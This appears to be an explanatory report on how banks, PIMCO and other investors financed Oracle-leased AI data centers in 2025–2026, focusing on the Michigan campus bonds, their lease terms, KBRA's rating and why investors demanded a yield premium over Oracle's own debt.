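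The margin on a loan is generally fixed when the bank and the borrower agree on the loan, so if buyers want a higher margin, the bank must lower the price. If SOFR is 4% and buyers want a margin of 3.5 points, a four-year loan with a margin of 2.5 points is worth about 96.7 cents on the dollar. If the borrower uses both one-year extensions, the loan is worth about 95.3 cents, because the buyer receives the lower margin for longer. These figures assume the borrower takes all the money at the start and repays it at the end. On the full $38 billion, a discount of 3.3 cents on the dollar would cost the sellers about $1.3 billion.

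Project Finance International compared the Vantage loans with a one-year loan that Morgan Stanley made in March 2026 to Core Scientific, a bitcoin miner that was moving into data centers. Both paid 2.5 percentage points over SOFR, but the Vantage lenders might have to wait six years to be repaid. The comparison is imperfect because Core Scientific was a much smaller company whose revenue had fallen by more than a third in 2025. But it suggests that lenders could earn the same margin elsewhere without committing their money for as long.

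Lenders' reaction to Oracle's plan to raise up to $50 billion from shares and bonds in 2026 is better evidence that some of them doubted its finances. They grew more comfortable with Oracle's projects after the announcement, according to the Wall Street Journal account that Hindustan Times republished in April. The plan made Oracle more likely to have the cash to pay its rent, but it did not directly give lenders more room under their caps, and those that bought the new bonds would have had less. Morgan Stanley's credit analysts still expected Oracle to need another $100 billion or more for 2027 and the first half of 2028.

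The two obstacles are related, because lenders commonly set lower caps for weaker companies. Oracle had a lower credit rating than Microsoft, Alphabet or Meta, and it was spending more cash than it earned. The Journal reported that lenders were giving those three companies nearly unlimited credit.

### How long the Vantage loans took to sell

The Journal reported that JPMorgan and other banks struggled for months to spread the risk of the Vantage loans. The unsold debt took up room on their balance sheets and made it harder to finance more projects for Oracle and OpenAI. In May 2026, Tech Newsday reported that JPMorgan and MUFG had spent more than six months trying to sell the loans, and that some banks had tried to sell pieces at a discount.

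Vantage gave a more favorable account. It said the banks had largely syndicated the loans in the last quarter of 2025, more than 50 lenders had joined, and all the underwriters had reached successful levels of syndication. It expected the loans to close in the second quarter of 2026.

These accounts can both be accurate. The banks may have placed most of the debt quickly and then spent months on the rest. Some banks that bought shares in the early rounds may also have tried to sell part of them later. Vantage would then have seen the loans as fully placed while its lenders were still looking for buyers. By April 2026 less than $1 billion remained to be sold, according to TechRepublic, so lenders had taken more than 97% of the package. The banks found the money for both campuses, but they had less capacity for new loans while they were looking for it.

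### Why Microsoft took the Abilene expansion

The planned expansion at Abilene is the clearest reported case of Oracle losing a project because of lenders. According to the Journal, lenders balked at financing the expansion with Oracle as the tenant, so Crusoe leased it to Microsoft instead. The location and developer stayed the same, which suggests that the lenders objected to Oracle. The case doesn't show whether they had reached their limit on exposure to Oracle or considered it too risky, because switching to Microsoft, a different and financially much stronger company, would have addressed either concern.

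Other accounts give OpenAI a larger role in the decision. In early March, Bloomberg Law's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026) reported that the plan had collapsed after negotiations dragged on over financing and OpenAI's changing needs. Meta then considered leasing the site, with help from the chipmaker Nvidia.

On March 9, Oracle called the reports about Abilene "false and incorrect." It said it was working closely with Crusoe and had completed the leasing for its 4.5-gigawatt commitment to OpenAI. Tom's Hardware pointed out that neither statement addressed whether Oracle had dropped the expansion. Oracle could have leased all the capacity it had promised OpenAI without using the extra land at Abilene.

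On March 27, Crusoe announced it would build two data center buildings and a 900-megawatt power plant for Microsoft next to the existing campus. Sachin Katti, OpenAI's head of compute infrastructure, said OpenAI had considered expanding there but decided to put the capacity elsewhere (O'Brien, 2026, *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want*).

OpenAI's explanation and the Journal's could both be true. If lenders would not finance the expansion for Oracle, or would only do so at a high price, other locations would have looked better to OpenAI. But since OpenAI's needs were also changing, it might have abandoned the expansion even if the loans had been available.

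Lenders were similarly cautious about the Michigan site. Some large banks that had financed other Oracle sites stayed out, and Related Digital chose Bank of America to lead the financing partly because the bank had less exposure to Oracle. The developer then turned to bonds to avoid the crowded loan market.

Oracle told the Journal that its partners had diversified their sources of capital and that construction remained on schedule. The Michigan bonds support the claim about diversification. They are also consistent with the Journal's account, since developers have more reason to seek other investors when banks are reluctant to lend.

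### The search for other buyers

Banks turned to insurers and private credit funds, which make or buy loans. Many of these investors held little Oracle-related debt, so they had more room under their own limits. But insurers usually avoid loans for unfinished buildings, which earn no rent and may be finished late or over budget.

To attract them, the banks obtained investment-grade ratings for the Vantage and New Mexico loans, which totaled $56 billion. The Financial Times' *Banks seek out new buyers for Oracle data centre loans* (2026) described such ratings as rare for construction debt. Oracle's long leases made them possible because the agencies could consider the future rent that would repay the loans. According to Wallstreetcn, Christine Brozynski, a partner at the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, said that almost all large data center deals now involved seeking a rating during construction.

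An investment-grade rating allows more investors to buy a loan but does not raise its return. Private credit funds often promise investors higher returns than banks expect, so they may want a discount. According to PERE Credit's *Real estate private credit gets its chance*, banks were also offering stakes in the Oracle-backed loans to funds that specialize in commercial property. Even with this wider search, banks did not find enough buyers for the New Mexico loans at full price and later offered them at a discount.

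Banks also looked for ways to pass on the risk without selling the loans. In a significant risk transfer, a bank keeps a group of loans but pays outside investors to cover part of any losses. The investors usually put up the money in advance by buying notes from the bank, and lose some of it if the loans go bad. The bank can then hold less capital against the loans and use the freed capital for new lending.

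Suppose a bank has $5 billion of loans and investors agree to cover the first $500 million of losses. If the loans lose $2 billion, the bank still loses $1.5 billion. This arrangement works best with hundreds of unrelated borrowers, because a few may default each year but a very large loss is unlikely. If Oracle pays the rent on every building, its default could damage all the loans at once. The bank would still bear most of that loss, and its limit on Oracle is meant to contain such losses.

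Frank Benhamou, a portfolio manager at Cheyne Capital, said that investors expected to earn more on data center deals than on a traditional risk transfer because the deals had few operators, extreme concentration and significant construction risk. *Morgan Stanley considers offloading some of its data-center exposure* (Duarte, Seligson and Scigliuzzo, 2025) reported that the bank had held preliminary talks about a data center risk transfer by December 2025. In May 2026, MT Newswires' *JPMorgan Chase, Other Major Banks Seek to Offload Risks* (2026) reported that JPMorgan, SMBC and MUFG were also considering risk transfers and private loan sales.

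A lender can also buy a credit default swap on Oracle, a contract that pays out if Oracle defaults on its own debt. This offsets some of the lender's exposure to Oracle as the tenant, but it doesn't cover the construction risk, because the swap may pay nothing if a building is late or too expensive while Oracle continues to pay its bondholders. The cost of this protection roughly quadrupled between late September 2025 and late March 2026. According to a Morgan Stanley research report cited by Duarte and colleagues, the lenders behind Oracle's construction loans were probably a key cause of the earlier part of that rise. If so, some of the increase came from lenders' demand to insure construction debt rather than from a change in Oracle's chances of default.

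Some lenders were still reducing their data center holdings in November 2026. One seller offered about a dozen loans worth $500 million in a single auction, according to *A Wall Street Mystery Seller Is Now Trying to Dump $500 Million* (Ehsan, 2026). The seller was reportedly the Dutch bank ING, which had not confirmed this. The package included a $25 million piece of the New Mexico debt and loans connected to Vantage, though not necessarily to Vantage's Oracle sites. Banks sometimes sell sound loans to reduce their exposure to an industry or free up capital, so the auction alone does not show that the seller expected the borrowers to default.

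## How did the Michigan site come to be financed with bonds, and what does its lease promise?

Related Digital, the developer of the Michigan campus, financed it with bonds because banks had little room for more Oracle-related loans and PIMCO was willing to buy most of the bonds. PIMCO wanted the debt to last about as long as Oracle's lease. The lease requires Oracle to start paying rent on a fixed date, even if a building is late, and to cover the costs of running the site. The bondholders depend mainly on that rent because they lent the money before the campus was finished.

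### From the announcement to the bond sale

OpenAI, Oracle and Related Digital announced the campus on October 30, 2025. Related Digital planned three single-story buildings of 550,000 square feet each on 250 acres in Saline Township, and said a consortium of investors and financial institutions was funding the project (Related Digital, 2025). But it did not complete the main financing until almost six months later.

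Township officials refused in September 2025 to let Related Digital build the project on farmland, but they later reached an agreement with the developer, according to BondbloX.

Blue Owl, a part-owner of the Abilene and New Mexico projects, had also discussed an equity investment in Michigan. On December 17, 2025, the Financial Times reported that it had withdrawn from a planned package of up to $10 billion. According to Newser's summary of that report, *Key Backer Walks Away From $10B Oracle AI Project* (2025), the talks had slowed as lenders, concerned about Oracle's growing debt, pushed for tougher terms. Oracle's shares fell more than 4% that day, according to SiliconANGLE's *Oracle spooks the stock market* (2025).

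Oracle disputed the report, telling Michigan Public (2025) that Related Digital had picked the best equity partner from a competitive group, "which in this instance was not Blue Owl," and that the final equity talks were on schedule.

The two accounts differ on whether Blue Owl left or Related Digital turned it down, and later events partly support each. Funds affiliated with Blackstone put in about $2 billion of equity, so Related Digital had another investor available. But raising the debt took until late April 2026, after months of what Barbuscia, Mutua and Wong called "stop-and-start negotiations" in *Oracle data centre US$16 bil financing gets over the line*. That fits the Financial Times' description of difficult lenders, which Oracle did not address in its statement.

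The lenders mainly wanted a guarantee that Oracle would keep paying rent regardless of how much of the campus it used, and Oracle agreed to revise some of the lease terms, BondbloX reported in April. If the rent had depended on use, a fall in OpenAI's demand for computing could have left the project company short of money even while Oracle was financially healthy. With a fixed rent, Oracle bears that loss. BondbloX did not specify which terms Oracle changed, but the final leases strongly favor the landlord.

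### Why PIMCO wanted long-term bonds

Bank of America, which was arranging the financing, first looked for cheaper debt with a shorter term. It and Related Digital preferred shorter debt that the project company could repay early. Dan Ivascyn, PIMCO's chief investment officer, had been willing to lead the financing since late 2025, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026). He wanted higher-yielding, long-term bonds that matched the length of Oracle's lease.

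If lenders had lost confidence in Oracle or in data centers by the time a shorter loan fell due, the project company might have been unable to borrow another $14 billion to repay it, even if Oracle had paid its rent on time. A bond that the rent gradually repays avoids this problem.

Early repayment was a separate dispute. If interest rates fell, the project company would want to pay off its 7.5% bonds and borrow at a lower rate. PIMCO would then get its money back when similar investments paid less. PIMCO eventually accepted an early repayment option on terms that protected its returns. Borrowers commonly provide this protection through a "make-whole" payment, which compensates investors for the interest they lose.

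Other investors had shown interest in the cheaper options, but banks were still trying to sell their earlier Oracle-related loans. Bank of America returned to PIMCO months later and accepted its main terms. The Next Web attributed PIMCO's large role to the retreat of US banks. But PIMCO had been interested before then, so the banks' reluctance probably strengthened its bargaining position more than it brought PIMCO into the deal.

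PIMCO could also take a much larger share than most lenders. Its roughly $10 billion of bonds equaled about 0.4% of the $2.3 trillion it managed. Ivascyn still said that PIMCO did not want an unusually large holding in AI infrastructure, and he personally approved each deal.

Bank of America sold the bonds on April 24, 2026. It acted with Goldman Sachs, Wells Fargo and Crédit Agricole as initial purchasers, according to Paul Hastings (2026), a law firm that advised the banks. Initial purchasers buy new bonds from the borrower and resell them to investors. The bonds fall due in 2045, and only large institutions could buy them. They sold for 98.75 cents on the dollar and raised about $13.8 billion.

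A disadvantage of financing an unfinished project with bonds is that the company normally receives all the money at once and owes interest on all of it. With a construction loan, the borrower usually draws money as bills arrive and pays interest only on the amount drawn. Interest on the Michigan bonds is $1.05 billion a year, which would total about $1.8 billion from the sale to January 2028, when the last building should be complete. Until rent begins, the project company has to pay the interest from the money it has raised and whatever it earns on unspent cash.

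### The contracts and the risks they move

A joint venture between Related Digital and Blackstone owns the project company, RD Michigan Property Owner I LLC. Its tenant is Oracle America Cloud Services LLC, a subsidiary whose rent Oracle Corporation guarantees. The credit rating agency KBRA (2026) put the campus at 974 megawatts, slightly less than the "more than a gigawatt" in the companies' announcements. It counted four buildings, three for computing and one called the Core. There are four leases, probably one for each building.

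| Contract term | Risk | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Parent guarantee of the rent | The Oracle subsidiary cannot pay | Oracle Corporation |
| Triple-net lease | Taxes, insurance or maintenance cost more than expected | Oracle |
| Date-certain rent | A building is still unfinished when rent is due to start | Oracle |
| No right to terminate for late delivery | Oracle no longer wants a building that arrives late | Oracle |
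| Few rent reductions | Oracle cannot use part of the site | Mostly Oracle |
| Landlord's consent to transfer the lease | A weaker company replaces Oracle as tenant | Oracle, unless the landlord agrees to the transfer |
| Guaranteed maximum price | The agreed building work costs more than planned | Generally the contractor, Walbridge |
| Related's limited construction guarantee | The project company cannot finish the campus | The Related Companies, up to a limit |
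| Contingency of 12.4% of the budget | Other costs rise | The project company, from money in its budget |

The parent guarantee matters because a subsidiary can have few assets. Without it, Oracle Corporation could in principle avoid the lease obligations by letting the subsidiary fail. The law firm Clifford Chance's *The Data Center Lease is the Bond* (2026) describes such a guarantee as the foundation of an investment-grade structure.

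Oracle can sublet the space, which allows OpenAI to use it. Oracle can also transfer the leases to an affiliate without the landlord's consent. A transfer would put bondholders at risk if it ended the guarantee, and Clifford Chance advises landlords not to release the original guarantor unless the new tenant meets agreed standards.

### What happens if a building is late

Date-certain rent starts on a fixed date even if the building is unfinished, which protects the project company from losing income when construction is delayed. For example, if a building is due in June 2027 and rent starts in January 2028, finishing in October 2027 would not affect the rent. If the builder finished in April 2028, Oracle would pay three months' rent for a building it could not use. That would be about $140 million for a building that accounts for a third of the campus's rent, assuming total rent of about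 $1.7 billion a year.

KBRA said the construction schedule left substantial time before the leases were expected to start. Oracle would therefore pay for an unfinished building only if construction ran far behind schedule. Even then, it has no right to terminate the lease for late delivery.

These terms differ from Doug Kehring's statement in December 2025 that Oracle pays nothing until it receives a finished data center. He may have been describing Oracle's usual leases, with Michigan as an exception. Or Oracle may have agreed later to rent that starts on a fixed date, when it revised its terms for the lenders. The difference may never matter in practice, because the gap in the schedule makes it likely that Oracle will have each building before its rent starts.

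Bondholders are still exposed to delays in two ways. If construction runs late, they depend on Oracle being able to pay rent on a building that is earning it nothing. The lease may also contain exceptions, such as a force majeure clause, but KBRA's rating announcement does not say whether it does.

### Who pays to run the campus

Once construction ends, the landlord does not have to maintain the buildings, including their structure. Many commercial leases make the landlord responsible for the roof and outer walls, so these terms are unusually favorable to the project company. Oracle has its own electricity contracts with DTE Energy, which last more than 17 years, and is paying for new transmission lines and a substation, according to Oracle (2025). A rise in power prices would therefore not reduce the money available to bondholders.

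Under a triple-net lease the tenant pays the property tax, so a tax cut on the Michigan site should save Oracle money. In July 2026 Oracle asked Saline Township to support a 50% tax cut for 12 years on about $44 billion of property, although earlier negotiations had assumed $4.8 billion, according to The Saline Post's *Saline Township Holds Off on Vote on Support of Oracle Tax Abatement*. The board first postponed its decision, then agreed to the full request, according to Meerschaert (2026), *Saline Township reverses course, gives full tax break to Oracle*. If the board had refused, Oracle would have paid more, but the project company's income after expenses should have stayed the same.

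The valuation is far above the campus's $16 billion cost, presumably because it includes the chips and other equipment that will go into the buildings. Related Digital's lawyer cited rising chip prices as one reason for the increase.

A landlord can also bear running costs through rent reductions. Data center leases often contain service levels, which are promises about things like power supply and temperature, and the tenant may receive credits against its rent if the landlord breaks them. KBRA did not expect the Michigan leases to include any service levels. In a separate rating of loans on 12 data centers owned by QTS, KBRA noted that the landlord did have obligations on power, backup fuel, voltage and environmental conditions. A serious power fault could therefore reduce the rent QTS receives, while Oracle would probably still owe full rent in Michigan.

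### The risk that construction goes wrong

The leases cannot protect bondholders if the project company runs out of money before it finishes the campus. KBRA called construction risk "elevated" because of the project's size, possible delays, and the limited supply of equipment and workers.

The contingency, which is money set aside for unexpected costs, is 12.4% of the budget, or roughly $2 billion if the budget is about $16 billion. KBRA estimated that replacing Walbridge would cost 7% to 13% of the guaranteed maximum price. That price is probably well below the full budget, which also covers land, interest and equipment the owner buys itself. If the guaranteed maximum price were $8 billion, for example, replacing Walbridge would cost about $560 million to $1 billion. The contingency would cover that, but the replacement could use up to about half of it, leaving less for other problems.

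Besides the contingency, investors have the guarantee from The Related Companies, Related Digital's parent. KBRA described the guarantee as limited but did not publish the limit, so it is hard to say how large an overrun it could cover.

The builder is scheduled to finish the campus in stages between December 2026 and January 2028, so a problem in the last building need not delay the first, and Oracle can start installing equipment before the whole site is ready. The time needed for installation may explain why Oracle expected to deliver computing power to customers only in the second half of 2027, more than six months after the first scheduled completion.

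In its preliminary rating, KBRA (2026) listed the final fit-out orders as pending. By the final rating a week later, on May 1, 2026, the project company had placed the last of its main equipment and fit-out orders. On June 1, Oracle (2026) said that all the buildings were under construction and the first of the three data center buildings was nearing completion.

Related Digital's lawyer told the township in July that construction was costing more than expected. He was explaining the increase from the much older $4.8 billion figure, so the project had not necessarily exceeded the budget that investors saw in April.

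### How long the lease and the debt last

Oracle and Related Digital have not published the length of the Michigan leases, but other facts suggest about 18 years. The Next Web reported that the bonds last 19.5 years, so they fall due in late 2045. KBRA said repaying them did not depend on Oracle renewing its leases. If rent starts in 2027 or early 2028, the first lease period must therefore last roughly 17.5 to 18.5 years to run until the bonds fall due. That matches the length of Oracle's electricity contracts and falls within the 15 to 19 years that Oracle gave for most of its leases that had not yet begun.

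The project company pays only interest for the first six years and repays the $14 billion over the next 13, according to The Next Web. The periods total 19 years, so at least one is probably rounded. Construction takes up part of the interest-only period, and the project company should then collect rent for about four years before it starts to repay the principal.

### Is there enough rent to pay the debt?

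KBRA measured the safety margin with the debt service coverage ratio, which is the cash available from rent divided by the interest and principal due in the same period. It expected the ratio to average 1.14, which means the project company would have $1.14 for every $1.00 due to its bondholders, leaving 14 cents for the owners or for unexpected costs.

Neither KBRA nor the companies have published the rent, but the ratio allows a rough estimate. As an illustration, suppose that the project company repaid the debt in equal payments twice a year over 17 years of rent. Each payment would be

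$14 billion × 0.0375 ÷ (1 − 1.0375⁻³⁴) ≈ $735 million.

That is about $1.47 billion a year. At a ratio of 1.14, the rent would be about $1.7 billion.

The Next Web reported a schedule with lower payments at first and higher ones later. The table shows the rent required in each period for a ratio of 1.14, assuming equal payments during the 13 years of repayment.

| Period | Yearly debt payments | Yearly rent at a ratio of 1.14 | Left after debt payments |
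|---|---|---|---|
| Interest-only years | $1.05 billion | $1.20 billion | $150 million |
| Repayment years | $1.70 billion | $1.94 billion | $240 million |
| Illustration with equal payments over 17 years | $1.47 billion | $1.68 billion | $210 million |

The actual rent probably rises by a fixed percentage each year, which Clifford Chance says helps a bond's rating, or else the principal payments start small and grow. A jump in rent from $1.2 billion to $1.9 billion when repayment starts is unlikely, and a flat rent of $1.7 billion would cover the early interest about 1.6 times but only just cover the later payments. KBRA's ratio is an average, so the margin could be wider in some years than in others.

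On these estimates, the owners would receive about $150 million to $240 million a year, a 7% to 12% return on their $2 billion of equity. They would also own the campus free of this debt in 2045.

### Why KBRA accepted a thin margin

With a ratio of 1.14, the rent could fall by only about 12% and still cover the debt payments. If the three computing buildings each brought in a third of the rent and the rent from one stopped, the ratio would drop to about 0.76. A 12% margin would be far too small for a hotel or a toll road, where income can easily fall by more than that in a bad year.

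At the Michigan site, the rent does not depend on how many computers are running, and Oracle pays the operating costs. If the leases work as KBRA describes and Oracle keeps paying, the project company's income should hardly vary. To explain its rating, KBRA cited the limits on termination and rent reductions, the fixed start date and the passing of costs to Oracle.

Raising the ratio from 1.14 to 1.3 would also do little to protect bondholders from the most serious risk, which is that Oracle stops paying altogether. It would help later if the landlord had to find another tenant at a lower rent. To cover the debt payments, the new tenant would need to pay about 77% of what Oracle had promised, rather than about 88%.

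The thin margin also helps explain why PIMCO insisted on long-term debt. If the project company had borrowed for a few years and then had to refinance the full $14 billion at a rate two percentage points higher, its interest would have risen by $280 million a year, more than any of the margins in the table.

### A rating of the lease

Clifford Chance argues that the rating of a data center bond is "in substance, a rating of the lease", because the tenant's rent is the main source of repayment. The firm worked on the Michigan financing and sells advice on such deals, so it has a reason to emphasize how much good drafting can achieve. But it also says that the tenant's credit and the guarantee set the highest rating a bond can reach, and that a well-written lease can only help the bond get there.

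The firm divides recent data center bonds into groups according to how much support the tenant gives:

- **The bond's rating follows the tenant's.** An investment-grade technology company leases the campus directly from a fixed date until the bond falls due. It or its parent also guarantees the rent or the value of the site. Clifford Chance puts the Michigan bonds here, along with those for Meta's campus in Louisiana.
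- **The bond is investment grade but has a lower rating because of its structure.** A strong company is the tenant or guarantees the rent, but investors face a risk such as unfinished construction or a large repayment that the borrower must refinance.
- **The bond is junk.** The tenant has no rating, or a strong company's support is missing, capped or delayed until rent begins. Investors therefore depend much more on the project itself.

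Meta agreed to compensate investors in its Louisiana data center if it left early or did not renew its lease, and the site's value had fallen below a set level, according to Advisor Perspectives. Oracle's first lease period in Michigan is long enough to repay the bonds, so investors there have less need for a promise about the building's later value.

The Michigan bonds arguably belong in the middle group, since they too paid for an unfinished campus. Clifford Chance's classification makes sense only if the date-certain rent and the construction guarantee remove most of the risk of lending before completion. KBRA considered the risk well mitigated, but investors still demanded a higher yield than on Oracle's own bonds.

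KBRA's ratings of other data centers also show that it considers more than the strength of a lease. It gave the QTS loans an A+, four levels above the Michigan bonds, even though QTS will probably have to refinance much of its debt. The QTS sites were already built, and several investment-grade leases supported the loans, while the Michigan bonds depend on one company's credit.

Oracle's credit has weakened since the bonds were sold. In April 2026, KBRA's BBB rating for the bonds was equivalent to Oracle's ratings from S&P, Moody's and Fitch. S&P downgraded Oracle in July, and its analysts said they had "underestimated the scale of the investments" Oracle's AI business needed, according to Urban Milwaukee's *Oracle’s Credit Rating Cut Amid Data Center Legal Battle with WI Regulators* (2026). The downgrade left KBRA's rating of the bonds one level above S&P's rating of Oracle, which guarantees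 the rent.

This is possible because each agency uses its own view of the tenant, and Clifford Chance notes that agencies can also treat the same lease term differently. KBRA warned that it could downgrade the bonds if Oracle's credit deteriorated, construction fell behind schedule or a weaker contractor replaced Walbridge. KBRA does not appear to have changed its rating by early December 2026. A one-level cut would leave the bonds at the lowest investment-grade rating, one level above junk.

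## Why did investors want more yield on the Michigan bonds than on Oracle's own?

Investors in both the Michigan bonds and Oracle's own bonds take the risk that Oracle stops paying, but the Michigan investors also take the risks of a single unfinished campus. The Michigan bonds are harder to sell, too. They yielded about 7.6% when Bank of America sold them, two-thirds of a percentage point to one point more than comparable Oracle bonds. Oracle's own credit risk accounted for much more of the yield, adding about two points to what government bonds paid.

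### The price and the investors' demands

The bonds pay 7.5% interest, fall due in 2045 and sold for 98.75 cents on the dollar, according to The Star's *Oracle's US$16bil data centre financing wraps*. A buyer earns slightly more than 7.5%, because the interest comes on a smaller outlay and the borrower eventually repays the full dollar. The yield is the rate *y* at which all the future payments, discounted to the day of the sale, add up to the price. If the bonds paid interest twice a year for 19.5 years and returned all the principal at the end, then for each $100 of bonds

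98.75 = 3.75 × (1 − (1 + *y*/2)⁻³⁹) ÷ (*y*/2) + 100 × (1 + *y*/2)⁻³⁹,

which gives a yield of about 7.62%. In fact the project company starts to repay principal after about six years. Investors therefore recover the discount sooner, and the yield is closer to 7.65%.

On the day of the sale, April 24, 2026, the Financial Times reported that investors were pushing for a higher yield amid concern about Oracle's debts and a flood of AI-related borrowing, according to Newsquawk's *Investors reportedly pushing for a higher yield* (2026). Some had asked for more than one percentage point above the yield on Oracle's bonds due in 2040, according to AI Directory's summary of the same report. They also wanted to remove a clause letting the project company repay the debt early.

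Newsbeast, a Greek news site, described the sale as already "covered", meaning investors had offered to buy at least as many bonds as the company wanted to sell. In Related Digital's announcement, a Bank of America executive credited strong investor demand for digital infrastructure. Both descriptions fit the Financial Times' account, since investors might buy a bond at 7.6% that they would refuse at 6.6%.

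Investors probably compared the Michigan bonds with Oracle's 2040 bonds because the project company repays its debt gradually. If it makes equal payments during the 13 years of repayment, investors get their principal back after about 14 years on average, or in about 2040. An ordinary Oracle bond due in 2045 returns no principal until that year.

### Splitting the yield into three parts

The yield on the Michigan bonds is the sum of the yield on US government bonds, the spread Oracle pays on its own bonds, and an extra amount for the project, which this report calls the project premium.

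The 20-year government bond yielded 4.88% on April 24, according to YCharts' *20 Year Treasury Rate* (2026). Two days earlier, the government had sold bonds due in 2046 at nearly the same yield, 4.883%, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Auction Results* (2026).

The best match for measuring Oracle's spread is an Oracle bond also due in 2045. It traded at 70.2 cents on the dollar and yielded 6.98% around April 9, according to BondbloX. The 20-year government yield was also 4.88% that day, so Oracle's spread was 2.1 points and the project premium was about 0.64 points.

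A comparison by average repayment date gives a larger premium. The 10-year government bond yielded 4.31% on April 24, according to *Bond Market Update* (2026), which puts a 14-year yield at roughly 4.54%. Oracle's spread seems to vary little with maturity. *Oracle Bonds Rally as It Signals Disciplined Funding Outlook* (Mutua, 2026) reported June 2026 spreads of 2 percentage points on a bond due in 2041 and 2.09 points on one due in 2052. If the spread on the 2040 bonds was 2.1 points in April, they yielded about 6.64%.

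| Part of the yield | Compared by final repayment, 2045 | Compared by average repayment, about 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| US government bond | 4.88% | About 4.54% |
| Oracle's spread | 2.10 points | About 2.10 points |
| Project premium | About 0.64 points | About 1.01 points |
| Michigan bonds | About 7.62% | About 7.65% |

By the second comparison, investors got roughly the extra yield they had asked for. The premium may have been slightly larger than either figure, because Oracle's credit seems to have improved a little between early April and the sale. Insurance against an Oracle default cost about 1.7 points a year just before April 28. It rose to 1.77 points that day, its highest since April 7, according to Treasury & Risk (2026).

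Oracle sold its own 20-year notes with a 6.55% coupon in February 2026, according to capefearadvisors. The Michigan bonds yielded 1.07 points more than that, but this gap overstates the extra yield investors wanted for lending to the project rather than to Oracle. By early April, Oracle's 2045 bonds yielded 6.98%, so about 0.43 points of the gap came from higher yields on Oracle's own debt.

Oracle's credit spread had widened a good deal since the previous autumn. Its 20-year notes of September 2025 carried a 5.875% coupon, when the 20-year government yield averaged 4.71%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 20-Year Constant Maturity* (2026). That implies a spread of about 1.2 points, compared with 2.1 in April. If the spread had stayed at its September level and nothing else had changed, the Michigan bonds would have yielded about 6.7%.

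### Why Oracle's credit sets a floor

The bondholders depend on Oracle's rent, so they may not be paid if Oracle cannot pay, even if the campus works perfectly. The project can also fail while Oracle is healthy, for example if the project company runs out of money before it finishes the buildings. The risk of a missed bond payment is therefore at least as high as the risk that Oracle stops paying rent, so investors would normally want at least the yield on Oracle's own bonds.

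Suppose there is a 1.5% chance each year that Oracle stops paying all its creditors, and a separate 0.5% chance that the project fails for another reason. The Michigan bonds then have about a 2% chance of default each year, compared with 1.5% for Oracle's own bonds. If investors lost half their money in either kind of default, the Michigan investors would need an extra 0.25 percentage points of yield just to cover the higher expected loss.

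The Michigan bonds could in principle have yielded less than Oracle's own, because their holders might fare better if Oracle defaulted. They have a claim on the campus, whereas Oracle's ordinary bonds have no particular property behind them. A bankrupt Oracle might also keep paying rent on a site it needed while it stopped paying its bondholders. The price in April shows that investors did not value these advantages enough to accept a lower yield.

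The cash flows behind the Michigan bonds are rent that Oracle guarantees. The Next Web therefore drew a misleading contrast when it explained the higher yield by saying that investors were lending against one facility's cash flows rather than Oracle's creditworthiness. KBRA treated the two as linked and said it could raise the bonds' rating after construction if Oracle's credit improved.

### Construction and early repayment

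Investors worried about construction delays, according to AI Directory. The date-certain rent covers much of that risk, but bondholders could still lose money if costs exceeded the contingency and Related's limited guarantee.

The size of the premium suggests that investors were worried about more than construction. One extra point of yield over the life of the debt is worth about 8.3% of the principal today, or $1.2 billion, if investors discount it at 7.5%. An extra 0.64 points is worth about $750 million. If a failed project cost bondholders half their money, those sums would compensate them for a chance of failure between about one in nine and one in six. That seems too high for a project with an investment-grade rating. But investors also want to be paid for uncertainty itself, so they may have thought failure was less likely than that.

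Construction risk also helps explain the argument over early repayment. Once the campus is open, a new lender would probably accept a lower yield. If the project company could replace the bonds with debt at 6.5% without a penalty, it would save $140 million a year while paying only interest. The bondholders would have held the bonds through the riskiest years, then lost the high income just as the debt became safer.

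A typical make-whole payment would usually cancel out the project company's gain from refinancing. If the terms PIMCO finally accepted include one, the early repayment clause would account for little of the final premium.

### One tenant, and what the campus is worth without it

Some investors were uneasy that Oracle was a tenant and not a part-owner, according to AI Directory. A company that owns part of a site loses its investment if the site fails, so it has a reason to support the project beyond what the contract requires. Oracle put no equity into the Michigan campus, and its obligations are limited to the lease and the guarantee.

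But the buildings will hold chips and servers that belong to Oracle or its customers. This equipment would be expensive to move and would earn nothing without power and cooling. That gives Oracle a reason to keep paying rent, though a weaker one as the equipment ages, unless Oracle or its customers replace it. Capacity's *Meta’s $12bn El Paso bond exposes AI debt repricing* (2026) puts the useful life of the graphics chips in such buildings at about three to five years.

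Capacity also warns that data center bonds can outlast several generations of chips, and that some of the leases behind them end before the debt does. Oracle's Michigan lease lasts long enough to repay the bonds, and Oracle owes the same rent even if the chips become obsolete. Obsolete chips would hurt bondholders mainly by making Oracle less able to pay the rent.

The lease does not protect investors if Oracle defaults and the next tenant pays a lower rent. Oracle would be most likely to default after demand for AI computing fell, which is also when it would be hardest to find another company that needed such a large campus. If Oracle instead got into trouble for its own reasons, such as too much debt, while demand stayed strong, another company might take the site at a similar rent, as Microsoft took the Abilene expansion. An investor who expects Oracle's troubles to coincide with a weak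 AI market should therefore want a larger premium than one who sees them as separate risks.

### A bond that is harder to sell and harder to value

The project company sold the bonds under Rule 144A, which lets a borrower sell to large institutions without a full public offering, as CNA's *PIMCO weighs $14 billion debt deal for Oracle's Michigan data center* explains. Those institutions can trade the bonds only among themselves. PIMCO's purchase of about $10 billion also left only about $4 billion for other investors.

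Oracle's own bonds have a much larger market than the Michigan bonds. In June 2026, Oracle had about $117 billion of bonds in Bloomberg's index of US investment-grade corporate bonds, more than any other company outside finance, according to Mutua. Funds that follow the index have a reason to hold them, so a seller can usually find a buyer. Investors commonly want a higher yield on a bond they may have trouble selling, whatever the terms of the lease behind it.

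Some institutions that heard about the sale early hoped to buy bonds in the private offering and sell some of them at a profit once more investors could trade them, according to Newsbeast. They must have expected later buyers to accept a lower yield. If they were right, part of the extra yield was a reward for buying early and in large amounts.

Newsbeast reported that Katie DeSplinter, a trader at the investment firm Capital Group, described such bonds as a new asset class for which investors had no ready-made models. An analyst can compare an Oracle bond with dozens of other Oracle bonds and with years of prices. In April 2026 there were some precedents for the Michigan bonds, including the October 2025 bonds for Meta's Louisiana campus. But there were few large bonds on unfinished AI campuses, and none of them had gone through a recession or a change of tenant. The part of the premium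 that comes from this unfamiliarity should shrink as developers sell more such bonds.

PIMCO's bargaining power may also have raised the yield, because a borrower that needs one investor to buy about 70% of an issue cannot easily make buyers compete.

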